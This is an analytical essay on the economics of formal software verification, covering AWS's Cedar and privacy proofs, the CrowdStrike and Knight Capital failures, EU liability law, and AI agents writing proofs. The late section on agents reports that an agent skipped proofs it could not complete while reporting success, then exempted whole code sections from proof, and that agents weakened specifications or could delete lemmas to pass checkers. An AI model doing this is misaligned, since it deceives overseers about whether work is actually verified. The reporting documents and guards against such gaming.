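Cedar is a language in which software developers write access rules for their own applications. In *How We Built Cedar*, Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) explain why they did their proofs on a model of Cedar rather than on the production code. They wrote the model in Lean, a programming language and proof checker, and the production version in Rust, a mainstream language. In their tests, the Lean model took 6 microseconds per decision and the Rust version took 10. They still preferred Rust for production because more programmers know it, it has better libraries, and bugs in Rust code are easier to trace.

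The model has 1,673 lines, the proofs 5,714 and the Rust production code 15,693. Every day, computers feed millions of random policies and requests to the model and the production code and compare the answers. Writing the proofs exposed four bugs, and random testing exposed 21. Ten of the 21 came from comparing the model with the production code, and some were minor, such as different names for the same function. Testing the production code alone, mostly the part that reads and prints policies, found the other 11. The team has no model for that part.

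The counts understate the value of proof. One of the four bugs could make the program that checks policies run forever, and random tests would almost never have generated an input that triggered it. But the proofs covered only the model, so they could not reveal an error in how the Rust code decides whether a user belongs to a group. The tests missed that error too.

### Random noise for privacy

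Some AWS customers analyse personal data using differential privacy, which adds random noise to each result so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is in the data. Suppose two databases differ by one person's record. For any set *S* of possible results, a method *M* must satisfy

*P*(*M*(first database) is in *S*) ≤ *e*^ε × *P*(*M*(second database) is in *S*)

If ε is 0.1, including someone's record can make a result at most about 10.5 percent more likely. This limit holds only if the noise follows exactly the right probability distribution. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds fractions, and researchers have used the rounding errors to extract private data.

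*Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (de Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues, 2024) describes noise generators that avoid fractions of this kind. The team proved in Lean that the generators produce the right distributions, as part of a project with more than 12,000 lines of proof. This would be hard to establish by sampling, because noise can look right and still leak information through its rarest values.

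AWS uses the proved generators but not the proved programs that calculate the private statistics, because connecting those programs to its optimised database would be harder. The proofs do not cover how long the generators take to run, which could also leak information.

### Whether proof pays through faster code

AWS engineers argue that formal methods earn money as well as prevent losses. They say they made some optimisations they "would not have dared" to make without checking them first. Engineers used TLA+ and P to cut a common operation in the database Aurora from two network round trips to one and a half. Engineers also made RSA, a widely used encryption method, up to 94 percent faster on one of Amazon's own processors, and proved the new code correct. At that speed, the same job takes about half the time.

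The expected-loss rule needs adjusting to cover this. Suppose an optimisation would save $5 million, but a mistake in it would cost $100 million. If engineers put the chance of a mistake at 10 percent, the expected loss is $10 million, so they leave the code alone. If a proof cuts the chance to 0.5 percent, the expected loss falls to $500,000 and the change becomes worth making. The proof is then worth up to $4.5 million, even though it prevents no loss that would otherwise have happened.

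The argument is sound, but the size of the gain is uncertain. The new access-control engine is three times as fast as one that had been in service for years, and a careful rewrite without proof might have achieved much of that speedup. The best evidence is that TLA+ exposed bugs in proposed optimisations of S3. Without that check, engineers would have had to forgo the changes or risk the bugs.

The noise generators are another example. One algorithm is faster for small amounts of noise and another for large amounts. Because the team had proved that both give the same distribution, it could let the program switch between them with only superficial changes to the privacy proofs. The combined program runs more than twice as fast as a published program that uses one of the algorithms. In slides from June 2026, the Lean project reports the same speedup over a different program, diffprivlib, but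 de Medeiros and colleagues found that diffprivlib is faster when the noise is small.

The savings from speed alone might take years to cover the cost of the access-control engine. AWS has not published the size of the team, but the paper has 38 authors. If the equivalent of ten engineers worked for four years at $250,000 a year each, the engine cost $10 million, or about $3,000 per line of Java, eight times as much per line as seL4. A third of the effort went into the compiler, which AWS may be able to reuse. If each call needs 10 microseconds less computing, a billion calls a second would free 10,000 processors. At two cents an hour each, that would save $1.75 million a year and cover the cost in nearly six years.

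### What Amazon's accounts leave out

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who worked on the projects at Amazon, and Brooker is an author of both the 2014 article and the 2025 review. The review reports "excellent returns" but gives no costs. None of the accounts gives the total spent on formal methods, describes a project that failed, or compares outages in services that did and did not use the methods. The published cases are probably the more successful ones.

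The proofs also cover small parts of AWS. S3 alone has more than 300 separate programs. The access-control engine depends on an unproved compiler and on 1,557 lines describing how Java's libraries behave, which the team assumed rather than proved. For Firecracker, which keeps customers' virtual machines apart, engineers proved key properties of the code each machine uses to communicate with its host. The seL4 team also recommends this strategy of proving only the critical core.

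Many outages have causes that these proofs do not address. If a server slows down briefly, the programs waiting for it may give up and send their requests again. The extra requests slow it further, and the system can stay overloaded after the original cause has gone. This can happen even when every program follows its specification. Brooker and Desai call such failures one of the most important causes of downtime in cloud systems. AWS engineers study them with simulations instead of proofs, and describe the simulation tools as still at an early stage.

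### Microsoft's SymCrypt

Microsoft takes a different approach with SymCrypt, its main cryptographic library. According to the Lean project's slides, its engineers are rewriting the library in ordinary Rust, using a tool called Aeneas to translate the code into Lean, and proving it correct there. AWS's access-control team, by contrast, had to write its engine in a special language and build a compiler for that language. The Cedar team considered Aeneas and other tools in 2024 but judged that none could yet handle its Rust code.

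Microsoft's engineers keep adding versions of SymCrypt's code tuned to particular processors and adapting the proofs to match, so SymCrypt may be further evidence that proof makes optimisation safer. Son Ho, who works on it, says "We are verifying code faster than we can write it," but the slides include no costs or speeds to support this. Cryptography is an unusually favourable case for proof, because published standards supply the specification, the code depends on few outside libraries, and a single library protects very many users.

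## The CrowdStrike outage and who pays for bugs

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike disabled millions of Windows computers. CrowdStrike could not undo its mistake as easily as Amazon can, because its software runs on its customers' computers. The customers also suffered most of the damage, as the crashes grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks. The bug was simple, and ordinary precautions would have caught it.

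### How the update crashed the machines

CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, watches a computer for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the Windows kernel, where it can see what every other program does but where one error can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the company releases new versions of Falcon after long testing and, between releases, sends out small files of rules that describe new attacks. These files are data rather than code, and CrowdStrike checked them much less thoroughly.

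In February 2024 a new version of Falcon added a type of rule for detecting attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange messages. The definition of this rule type had 21 fields, but the code that applied the rules supplied only 20 values. For months this did no harm, because every rule had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts any value, so the program never tried to read the missing one.

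On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out two more rules, and one of them required a particular value in the 21st field. The program did not check the length of its list of values, so it read past the end into memory it could not use, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike had several chances to catch the mistake:

- When engineers built the program, their tools did not compare the number of fields in the definition with the number of values in the code.
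- All 12 automated test cases had a wildcard in the 21st field.
- A stress test used a rule that matched every possible value, so it skipped the missing one too.
- The tool that checked new rules relied on the definition, which promised 21 values, and approved the file.
- Nobody ran the two new rules on a working copy of Falcon before sending them out.

Several earlier files of the same type had worked in the field, but like Ariane 4's flights, they had never exposed the code to the conditions that made it fail.

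CrowdStrike sent the file to all its customers at once instead of starting with a small group. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Falcon loads early when a computer starts, so an affected machine usually crashed again before it could download the correction. Someone had to start each machine in a repair mode and delete the file. If the disk was encrypted, that person often needed a 48-digit recovery key first. At 15 minutes each, repairing 8.5 million machines would take about 2.1 million hours, or more than 1,000 person-years. CrowdStrike reports that about 99 percent of its Windows installations were online again by 29 July, ten days after the crash.

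### What the outage cost its customers

The figure of 8.5 million machines comes from Microsoft. Doan and Day (2024) point out in *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1%* that this was a tiny share of all Windows computers. The damage was still large because Falcon's customers include many big companies that run airports, hospitals and banks.

The most widely quoted estimate of the loss appeared within a week, in Parametrix's *CrowdStrike’s Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024). Parametrix sells insurance against computer outages and monitors the services of about 6,000 technology companies. It judged that the outage had disrupted 124 of the 499 Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft, and used its own model to estimate their direct losses at $5.4 billion. The report does not explain how the model calculates losses from a disruption.

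The Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* puts losses at $1.94 billion in healthcare, $1.15 billion in finance and $0.86 billion in air travel. According to Claims Journal's *Fortune 500’s Insured Losses for CrowdStrike Could Reach $1 Billion* (2024), the average loss per company ranged from $6 million for manufacturers to $143 million for airlines.

Two airlines' later claims allow a rough check on the $860 million estimate for the industry. Delta Air Lines put its loss at $550 million, less $50 million saved on fuel, the Australian broadcaster 2LT reported. United Airlines puts its loss at $113.7 million. Together they account for about $614 million, so the estimate is plausible, even though Delta lost 3.5 times the average.

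The true total must be higher than Parametrix's estimate of $5.4 billion, which left out smaller companies, companies outside the United States, knock-on effects on other businesses, and losses to the public. The outage disrupted travel for 1.4 million Delta passengers. If each lost half a day worth $100, their losses alone would add $140 million.

Parametrix expected insurers to pay only 10 to 20 percent of the losses from the CrowdStrike outage, because large companies agree to bear the first part of any loss themselves and buy too little coverage for a loss of this size. Gorelick (2024) reports that two other insurance-industry firms also expected most of the damage to be uninsured.

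### The missing safeguards

CrowdStrike's engineers wrote code to check the number of fields on the day of the outage. Six days later they added a bounds check, which makes the program check the length of its list before reading from it. The speed of these repairs suggests that both would have taken little work to make in advance. Testing each new rule on a few real machines would also have exposed the bug, since the bug crashed computers soon after they received the file.

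A bounds check helps only if the program then continues safely. Ariane 5's reference unit detected its failed conversion and shut itself down. A program that did the same inside the Windows kernel would still have stopped the computer.

Gradual release would have limited the damage even if every test had missed the bug. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1 percent of the affected machines, about 85,000 would have crashed. The crashes would have been obvious within minutes, and at the same average loss they would have cost about $54 million.

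Gradual release has a drawback for security software. CrowdStrike sends out rule files to stop new attacks quickly, and customers who receive them later wait longer for protection. That is probably why the company sent them to everyone at once. But an hour's wait would have been enough to catch this bug, and CrowdStrike now releases the files in stages and lets customers choose when to receive them.

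Trying to prove the absence of run-time errors would also have exposed the bug, because the prover could not have shown that the program stayed within its list for every possible rule file. Testing on a single machine would have revealed the same bug at a lower cost.

### What CrowdStrike paid

An externality is a cost that falls on someone other than the person whose decision causes it. CrowdStrike decided how much to test its rule files, but its customers and their passengers and patients bore most of the loss when the testing proved inadequate. Kleppmann's argument implies that the photo app's developer and users were in the same position, though far less was at stake.

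CrowdStrike's accounts show roughly how much of the loss it bore. Its *Commitments and Contingencies* records outage expenses, after insurance, of $60.1 million in the financial year to January 2025 and $117.7 million in the next. According to CrowdStrike (2026), the first half of the following year added only $3.6 million, because insurance and other recoveries offset most of the new costs. The company also gave customers credits worth about $60 million to keep their business. These amounts total about $240 million, or 4.5 percent of Parametrix's partial estimate of its customers' losses. Much of this went on lawyers and extra testing, so customers received even less.

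The $240 million leaves out sales that CrowdStrike lost. Its share price fell by more than a third in about two weeks but later rose well above its old level. The fall must have worried its managers more than the legal bills did. secwatch.observer's *CrowdStrike to acquire Zscaler for $43.9B in all-stock deal* (2026) reports that yearly recurring revenue had reached $6.26 billion in the quarter to October 2026, 27 percent more than a year earlier, and that CrowdStrike had agreed to buy Zscaler, another large security company.

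The expected-loss rule therefore gives different results for the seller and for everyone affected. The table lists the break-even points, using assumed costs for the safeguards.

| Safeguard | Break-even if only CrowdStrike's $240 million counts | Break-even if customers' $5.4 billion counts |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 for checks and a test on real machines | 1 in 2,400 | 1 in 54,000 |
| $5 million for a system of gradual release | 1 in 48 | 1 in 1,080 |
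| $20 million for proofs about the code in the kernel | 1 in 12 | 1 in 270 |

The externality matters most in the lower rows. A company that thought it had a 1 in 200 chance of such an outage would not pay $20 million to remove that risk, although its customers would gain an expected $27 million. But the investment in the first row was probably worthwhile for CrowdStrike even if it ignored its customers' losses, so the externality does not fully explain why the company left out the cheap checks. It more likely underestimated the chance that a data file could crash a computer.

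### The lawsuits

Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights and took several days longer to recover than other American airlines. It sued CrowdStrike in Georgia in October 2024. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports that Delta accuses the company of releasing the update with almost no testing, without a staged rollout and without Delta's consent. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame the slow recovery on Delta's old computer systems. Fortune (2024) reports that Delta's chief executive said CrowdStrike had offered only free consulting advice, while CrowdStrike said its own chief executive had contacted him and received no reply.

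In May 2025 the judge dismissed some of the fraud claims but let Delta try to prove gross negligence (Reuters, *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*, 2025). CrowdStrike's lawyer predicts that the contract will cap whatever remains at less than $10 million, which would be under 2 percent of Delta's loss (Transportation Today, *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*). Georgia courts generally do not let a contract excuse gross negligence, so Delta has a strong reason to prove that the testing was reckless rather than just poor. If Delta won the full $500 million, CrowdStrike's total cost would triple to about $740 million, still only 14 percent of Parametrix's estimate.

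CrowdStrike's quarterly report of June 2026 says the two sides were still gathering evidence, and that in May a federal appeals court had upheld the dismissal of a suit by airline passengers. Courts have dismissed the shareholders' suits too. The company has offered settlements to some customers, but describes the amounts as immaterial and says insurance will cover them in full.

United turned to its insurers instead. It had up to $200 million of cover for losses above the first $50 million. United says seven insurers paid and an eighth, Homesite, refused to pay its $5 million share (Insurance Business, *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim*, 2026). The insurer argues that third parties have already compensated United in full (Law360, *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*). Whoever wins, United and its insurers bear the loss rather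 than CrowdStrike, and the insurers recover their share through premiums.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost its own money because of a software failure. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, described the failure in an October 2013 order.

In July 2012 Knight was preparing its order-routing software for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had never deleted. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and no colleague checked the work.

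When the market opened on 1 August, orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and switched on Power Peg. An earlier change had disconnected the counter that tracked when an order was complete, so Power Peg kept trading. While handling 212 customer orders, Knight's system made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Engineers suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working, which spread the fault to those servers. Before the market opened, 97 automatic emails about the problem had gone out, but nobody acted on them.

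Knight put its loss at about $440 million, and the regulator later put it at more than $460 million. Within days the firm had to raise $400 million from investors, who received most of the company in return. A rival merged with it the following year. The regulator fined Knight $12 million for lacking the controls brokers must have on their orders.

Having a second technician spend an hour comparing the servers, at a cost of $100, would have been worthwhile if it cut the chance of this loss by just 1 in 4.4 million. Knight had a strong financial reason to make that check, just as Boeing had a strong reason to run the missing test on Starliner. Making companies bear the losses from their own decisions gives them a motive to look for such mistakes, but does not ensure that they will.

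### How European law shifts the cost

Software contracts usually limit what a seller must pay, often to the fees the customer has paid over a year or two. In many countries, people who have no contract with the seller, such as stranded passengers, also find it hard to recover purely financial losses from it. Two European laws shift some of the cost back to the seller, but neither was fully in force at the start of December 2026.

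The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software, including software that runs in the cloud. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into their own law. In a state that misses the deadline, a victim generally cannot rely on the directive itself to sue a private company. The previous directive, from 1985, still applies to older products.

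Liability under the directive is strict, so the victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the case is technically very complex, a court can presume the defect or the causal link when the victim shows that it is likely. A manufacturer cannot exclude this liability by contract. It also cannot argue that the product was sound when sold if the defect came from a later update under its control, as it did in CrowdStrike's case.

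Even so, the directive would have changed little in July 2024. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property not used solely for work, or loss of personal data. Delta could not have claimed for its lost revenue, nor a passenger for a missed holiday. A patient whose treatment failed because a hospital's computers were down might have had a case. The directive therefore adds most to a seller's expected loss when software can hurt people, and almost nothing when it can only cost businesses money.

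The Cyber Resilience Act, also from 2024, applies before any failure happens. It requires makers of software and connected devices to assess security risks, deliver products without known exploitable weaknesses, and supply security updates, normally for at least five years. From 11 September 2026, makers must also report weaknesses that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. Most other duties start on 11 December 2027. The act puts antivirus products in a class with stricter rules for showing that they comply, much as aviation standards require more work for more dangerous functions.

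The largest fine under the act is €15 million or 2.5 percent of a company's annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. CrowdStrike expects revenue of about $6 billion this financial year, so its maximum fine would be about $150 million. A fine of that size would make the table's break-even points noticeably easier for the company to reach, but it applies to breaches of the security requirements, and an outage is not by itself a breach.

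### The case against strict liability

Some people would extend strict liability to business losses, so that CrowdStrike would owe Delta its $500 million without proof of negligence. Opponents argue that companies would then release software more slowly. For security software, that delay could be harmful because it would give attackers more time.

Boehm's model of when to stop testing gives a rough idea of the delay. Counting all the losses in Parametrix's estimate would multiply CrowdStrike's own loss by about 22. By Boehm's figures, a commercial company whose losses from defects rose by that factor should move up one level of assurance, from nominal to high, which makes its schedule about 10 percent longer. That delay is significant but would hardly stop development. Strict liability also does not require perfection, because a seller still gains nothing by spending more on a safeguard than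 the loss it prevents.

The burden on small firms is a more serious objection. If compliance, legal advice and insurance cost $200,000 a year, a firm with $1 million in revenue would spend a fifth of it on them, while CrowdStrike would hardly notice the expense. Small firms may also go bankrupt after a large failure, so the threat of a huge award gives them little extra reason to be careful. Even CrowdStrike held only about as much cash in October 2026 as its largest American customers lost in the outage. Insurance can help, and insurers could require gradual releases as a condition of cover. But one bug can hit every customer of a product on the same day, which makes such losses hard for an insurer to spread.

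Volunteers who write open-source software, which anyone may use and change for free, could not pay for insurance, and many would probably stop publishing. The European laws address this by exempting open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a product it sells becomes responsible for the result. It seems right for the company to bear the cost, because it earns money from the product and can pay to test it, though this may also discourage companies from using small projects that nobody has checked.

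Opponents also point out that customers can reduce their own losses. Other airlines ran the same software and recovered much sooner than Delta. If CrowdStrike had to pay for every cancelled flight, airlines would have less reason to keep their systems easy to repair. The United States government investigated Delta's slow recovery and has closed the case, according to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*. A court can partly address this objection by reducing the award when the victim contributed to the damage, as the European directive allows. But deciding how much of a five-day failure was Delta's own fault would take years of expert argument.

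Large customers could in principle bargain for better terms. An airline, for example, could offer to pay CrowdStrike to accept more liability. But this works badly when buyers cannot judge the product's quality, and few customers could have known that CrowdStrike released rule files to everyone at once instead of in stages. Passengers also had no part in the contract.

A narrower rule would hold sellers liable for business losses only when they had skipped established good practice. The US government's 2023 cybersecurity strategy proposed something similar, with protection from lawsuits for companies that develop their software carefully, but Congress did not enact it during that administration. Such a rule resembles the British approach to good practice in workplace safety. It would have covered CrowdStrike's missing bounds check and its release to everyone at once, and it would cost careful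 companies little. It would do less to encourage expensive measures such as proof, since a seller could meet the standard without them.

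## Verified software written by AI agents

Proofs that software is correct could become common without any change in the law if they became cheap enough. Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that they would, because AI would write them. He argued that for most systems, bugs cost less than the proofs that would eliminate them, and that AI would reverse this. The seL4 proof took about half a person-day per line of code, and Kleppmann guessed that only a few hundred people in the world could write such proofs.

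An AI agent is a language model that works on a task on its own, writing files, running tools and using the results to decide what to do next. Kleppmann thinks proofs suit such agents unusually well. Language models make mistakes that look plausible, and in ordinary code a person has to find them. A small program called a proof checker rejects every invalid step in a proof, and the agent tries again. Agents also write code faster than people can review it, so he expects AI to increase the need for proof as well as lower its cost.

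When Kleppmann wrote this, a specialist still had to guide the work. Several groups have since published results that allow a first check of his prediction.

### A collection of security software

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), by an engineer at the German security company secunet, gives the most detailed account of costs. It describes a collection of programs in SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada that tools can analyse mathematically. A tool called GNATprove works out which statements, called proof obligations, must hold if a program is correct, and automatic provers then try to prove them. For example, if the program reads an entry from a list, one obligation is that the entry's position lies within the list.

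The agent wrote the specification, the code and the hints the prover needed, and used the error messages to correct its work. A supervisor set the general direction, reviewed the results and watched for cheating, but never wrote code or proof steps. After each project, the agent recorded what it had learned in a file of instructions for the next one.

The collection has 77,700 lines, and agents wrote all but about 1,800 of them. It covers encryption, the protocols that secure internet connections, and a messaging program. GNATprove proved all 49,280 proof obligations.

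Three of the modules together took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in AI model fees. One of them was FrodoKEM, a method for two computers to agree on a secret key even if an attacker has a quantum computer. A junior developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 working hours, for a comparable program and proof. The supervisor needed about six hours, a 40-fold saving. Philipp's lower estimate, which counts more of the time spent on review and the instruction file, is 20-fold.

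At a labor rate of $125 an hour ($250,000 a year), the three modules cost about $2,200. One module alone has 3,800 lines, so the three together cost less than 60 cents a line, compared with $362 a line for seL4. But Philipp's "20 to 40 times" comes from one module and one junior developer, and Philipp calls the comparison illustrative. It also concerns the weaker kind of proof.

### What the agents proved, and what they missed

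FrodoKEM, all the other quantum-resistant methods and the protocols have been proved only to be free of run-time errors. The agents proved functional correctness for simpler parts, such as the hash functions (which turn any data into a short fingerprint) and AES, a standard method of encryption.

| Part of the collection | Lines | Strongest proof | Obligations per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption library | 33,100 | Functional correctness for some methods, absence of run-time errors for the rest | 1.05 |
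| Connection protocols and messaging | 25,500 | Absence of run-time errors | 0.26 |
| Certificate authority | 17,300 | Functional correctness for the parts that read incoming data, otherwise absence of run-time errors | 0.16 |
| Hash map, written by a person | 1,800 | Functional correctness | 2.8 |

The hash map, a data structure for fast lookups, needed about ten times as many proof obligations per line as the protocols. This is a rough measure because obligations differ in difficulty, but it suggests that the saving on FrodoKEM is a poor guide to the cost of proving functional correctness.

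The proofs missed some faults, including one in the agent's version of SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. SSH makes its encryption keys by hashing several pieces of data in a fixed order, and the agent swapped two of the pieces. The opening exchange between the computers still worked because it did not use those keys. The error appeared only when the program tried to exchange an encrypted message with OpenSSH, an independent implementation.

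In another fault, the agent's FrodoKEM code always packed two bits of the message into each number, which is right only for the smallest of FrodoKEM's sizes. Official test data for the larger sizes exposed the mistake.

In both cases nobody had specified the property that the code violated, so GNATprove did not check it. Philipp suggests that standards bodies publish their standards in a formal language as well as in prose, so that a misreading would make a proof fail. Until then, the most important tests come from outside the project, because an agent that misreads a standard can make the same mistake in both the code and its tests.

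The agent also cheated. SPARK has an instruction that makes the prover accept a statement without proof. On an early module, the agent used it to skip proofs it could not complete, then reported success. A person noticed, and Philipp added a rule against it. The agent then began marking whole sections of code as exempt from proof. Philipp could not ban this outright because some code, such as the networking code, has to be exempt. A person therefore still has to check which parts the proof covers.

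### Rewriting the proofs of Iris

Philipp's automatic provers handled nearly all the obligations. For harder properties, someone has to construct the proof step by step, as the seL4 team did. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) uses Iris as its test case, a large library for proving that programs work when several tasks share the same memory. An expert can spend hours or days on a single Iris lemma.

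The researchers deleted the proof of every lemma in the four core parts of Iris, kept the statements, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to write new proofs. Their system, Aria, had no access to the internet or to the project's history. It proved all 4,257 lemmas in about 380 hours of model time, with no human intervention after the start. It proved 79 percent of them on the first attempt, and the hardest took 4.7 hours. If an expert averaged only one hour per lemma, the same work would take about two person-years.

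An agent that can edit the file can satisfy the proof checker by deleting a lemma or weakening its statement, so Aria also checked after each attempt that the original lemma was still there and unchanged.

Iris has been public for about a decade, so the model may have seen the original proofs in training. Kan and colleagues respond that the new proofs differ from the old ones except in trivial cases. They also gave Aria 72 lemmas that nobody had proved in Lean, and it proved them all. This is good but not conclusive evidence against memorization, because older versions of those lemmas already had proofs in Coq, another proof system.

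A larger limitation is that experts had already decided what to prove. They had broken the theory into thousands of small statements, each true and useful for proving the next, which is a large part of the work. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) report that in a project for the Ethereum blockchain, AI provers handled routine lemmas well, but people still had to design the specifications and find the invariants. The sample was small, and the researchers expected the division of labour to shift.

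### Proving seL4 again

seL4 is a natural test for AI provers because its theorems are public and its original cost is known. An early attempt with GPT-4 proved 27 percent of a selected set of theorems. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, reached 52 percent on a different set of 660. In July 2026 He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, reported 77.6 percent on a set of more than 2,700.

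The 77.6 percent overstates how much work the system could take over, because it succeeded mostly on short proofs. The theorems it proved account for only 36 percent of the lines in the human proofs, and it proved only about a fifth of the theorems whose human proofs were longer than ten lines. He and colleagues also estimate that experts working with the system would save 80 percent of their proof-writing effort. They gave the system more and more of each human proof, from the beginning, until it could finish the rest. The estimate assumes that the expert writes the right opening lines on the first try, although finding them is often the hard part.

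These results probably reflect the models more than seL4's difficulty. He and colleagues used small models that a company could run on its own computers, while Aria used one of the strongest models then available.

The cost of a complete new proof is much less certain. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree*, estimate $0.9 million to $1.8 million. They count about 70,000 proof goals in seL4, or 140,000 including those that the team later revised, and multiply by $12.60 a goal. That price is one agent's average over several benchmarks, and none of it comes from seL4. The same paper gives other prices, which lead to very different totals:

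| Price per goal | Source of the price | 70,000 goals | 140,000 goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.17 | Xu and colleagues' own agent on competition mathematics | $12,000 | $24,000 |
| $12.60 | The agent used for the estimate | $0.9 million | $1.8 million |
| $68 | Another agent on a harder mathematics competition | $4.8 million | $9.5 million |

seL4's two main proofs took 11 person-years, worth about $1.5 million at the team's rate. So at $12.60 a goal AI would save little or nothing, and at 17 cents it would save nearly everything. An average price also hides the hardest goals. In *Vero* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build whole verified programs, tripling the spending on one set of tasks raised the share of specifications met from 65 to 87 percent. Each additional percentage point therefore cost about six times as much as the earlier ones.

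Better evidence comes from the small teaching kernel xv6, which two MIT researchers verified with Claude agents. According to *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, the kernel has 6,657 lines, the proof has 1.6 million, and the work took 102 days from the first idea. The proof exposed ten bugs in the kernel, some of which could crash it. If both researchers worked on nothing else, they spent about 0.56 person-years. At $250,000 a year, that is $140,000, or $21 a line, about a seventeenth of seL4's cost per line.

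This is close to Philipp's lower figure, although for a much stronger kind of proof. But the researchers are leading experts on operating systems and verification, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. The proof also does not cover some properties, such as whether every program keeps making progress.

Agents also made the proof much easier to maintain. Whenever the researchers changed the kernel, an agent repaired all the proofs within several hours, whereas one change to seL4 took about a person-year of proof repairs. If agents can do the same for other systems, frequent change is a much weaker objection to proof than it was when DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis raised it.

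### Why the specification becomes the main cost

In the seL4 project, writing the specifications took about half a person-year and the two main proofs took 11 person-years. If the proofs took one-twentieth as much work, or 0.55 person-years, the specifications would account for nearly half of the total instead of 4 percent. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) similarly argues that AI has reduced the work needed to produce proofs but not, by itself, the work needed to trust them.

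One way to save this cost is to reuse existing fuzz tests, small programs that feed random data to a library and check for crashes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described a project with the verification company Theorem on 123 open-source libraries that already had such tests. The team automatically turned 239 of the tests into theorems, each stating that a test never fails on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. Claude then wrote 180 million lines of proofs and found hundreds of bugs in the process.

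Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, object that a fuzz test uses a library in only one way. They built a small library that returns data in pieces. Before each read, the library should limit the request to the data that remains, but it mistakenly limits it to the total size. With 64 bytes of data and two reads of 40 bytes, the second read starts at byte 40 and runs 16 bytes past the end. The fuzz test opens the data, reads once and closes it, so the proof succeeds despite the bug.

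Lim and colleagues propose replacing each fuzz test with one that tries every legal sequence of calls, and have published such tests for 29 libraries. These tests are harder to prove because the prover has to consider sequences of any length. Somebody also has to specify which sequences are legal.

Another option is to let the AI write the specification too. *SpecAgent* (2026) does this for C programs at an average of 62 cents each, whereas people took five months to specify and verify one program that reads security certificates. But Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, collect evidence that AI-written specifications are often wrong. When researchers asked Claude to describe how the database Etcd keeps its copies consistent, it essentially reproduced the textbook version from a research paper, which had little to do with Etcd's code. Across the leading models, such descriptions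 were almost always valid as formal text, but only about 46 percent matched the code.

A specification can also be so weak that its proof is worthless. In one test, researchers gave an AI translator the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The translator silently declared *x* to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, so a proof checker will accept the claim as true.

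The same thing happened in the xv6 project. The researchers believed they had a theorem about what survives a power failure, but it assumed that every restart began with a fresh disk. An agent had recorded this assumption in a long project document, but the researchers learned of it only when they asked whether any work was unfinished. Earlier, when specifications and proofs were in the same file, agents had sometimes weakened a specification to make the proof easier.

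People therefore have to read the specifications, whose length depends on the program. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) describes a reviewer who checks a 25-line specification instead of the code. That is plausible for one function, but seL4's abstract specification has about 3,000 lines for roughly 10,000 lines of C. Reading specifications is also harder than ordinary code review because few programmers know the notation. Kleppmann accepts that reading and writing specifications takes expertise, but thinks AI can help by translating between formal and ordinary language, and that the risk of translation errors is manageable.

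Programs with an independent reference, such as a published standard or an old version to copy, avoid much of this cost.

### What becomes worth proving

In the first break-even example, high assurance added $9.6 million to the cost of a 10,000-line program. If that added cost fell by a factor of 20, it would be $480,000. If the specification accounted for 4 percent of the work, as it did for seL4, and became no cheaper, the total would be about $880,000. Both figures are higher than the $210,000 that xv6's rate would give.

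| Cost of one failure | By hand, $9.6 million | 20 times cheaper, $480,000 | The same, but no saving on the specification, $880,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | 3.2 percentage points off the chance of failure | 0.16 points | 0.29 points |
| $5 million | 1.9 failures prevented | 9.6 points | 18 points |
| $50,000 | 192 failures prevented | 10 failures prevented | 18 failures prevented |
| $2 | 4.8 million failures prevented | 240,000 failures prevented | 440,000 failures prevented |

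The change matters most for software in the middle of the table. If a program has a 5 percent chance of one serious failure over its life, proof by hand is worthwhile only if that failure would cost more than $192 million, as the loss of a spacecraft or an airliner might. If the proof costs $880,000, the threshold falls to about $18 million. Many payment systems, factory controllers and cloud services could cause a loss that large if they failed.

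For example, the earlier CrowdStrike comparison assumed that proofs about the company's code in the Windows kernel would cost $20 million, and a company expecting a 1 in 200 chance of an outage would not have bought them. At $1 million, the proofs would cost less than the $1.2 million of expected loss they removed, even if the company ignored its customers' losses. Testing each new rule file on a real machine would still have been cheaper.

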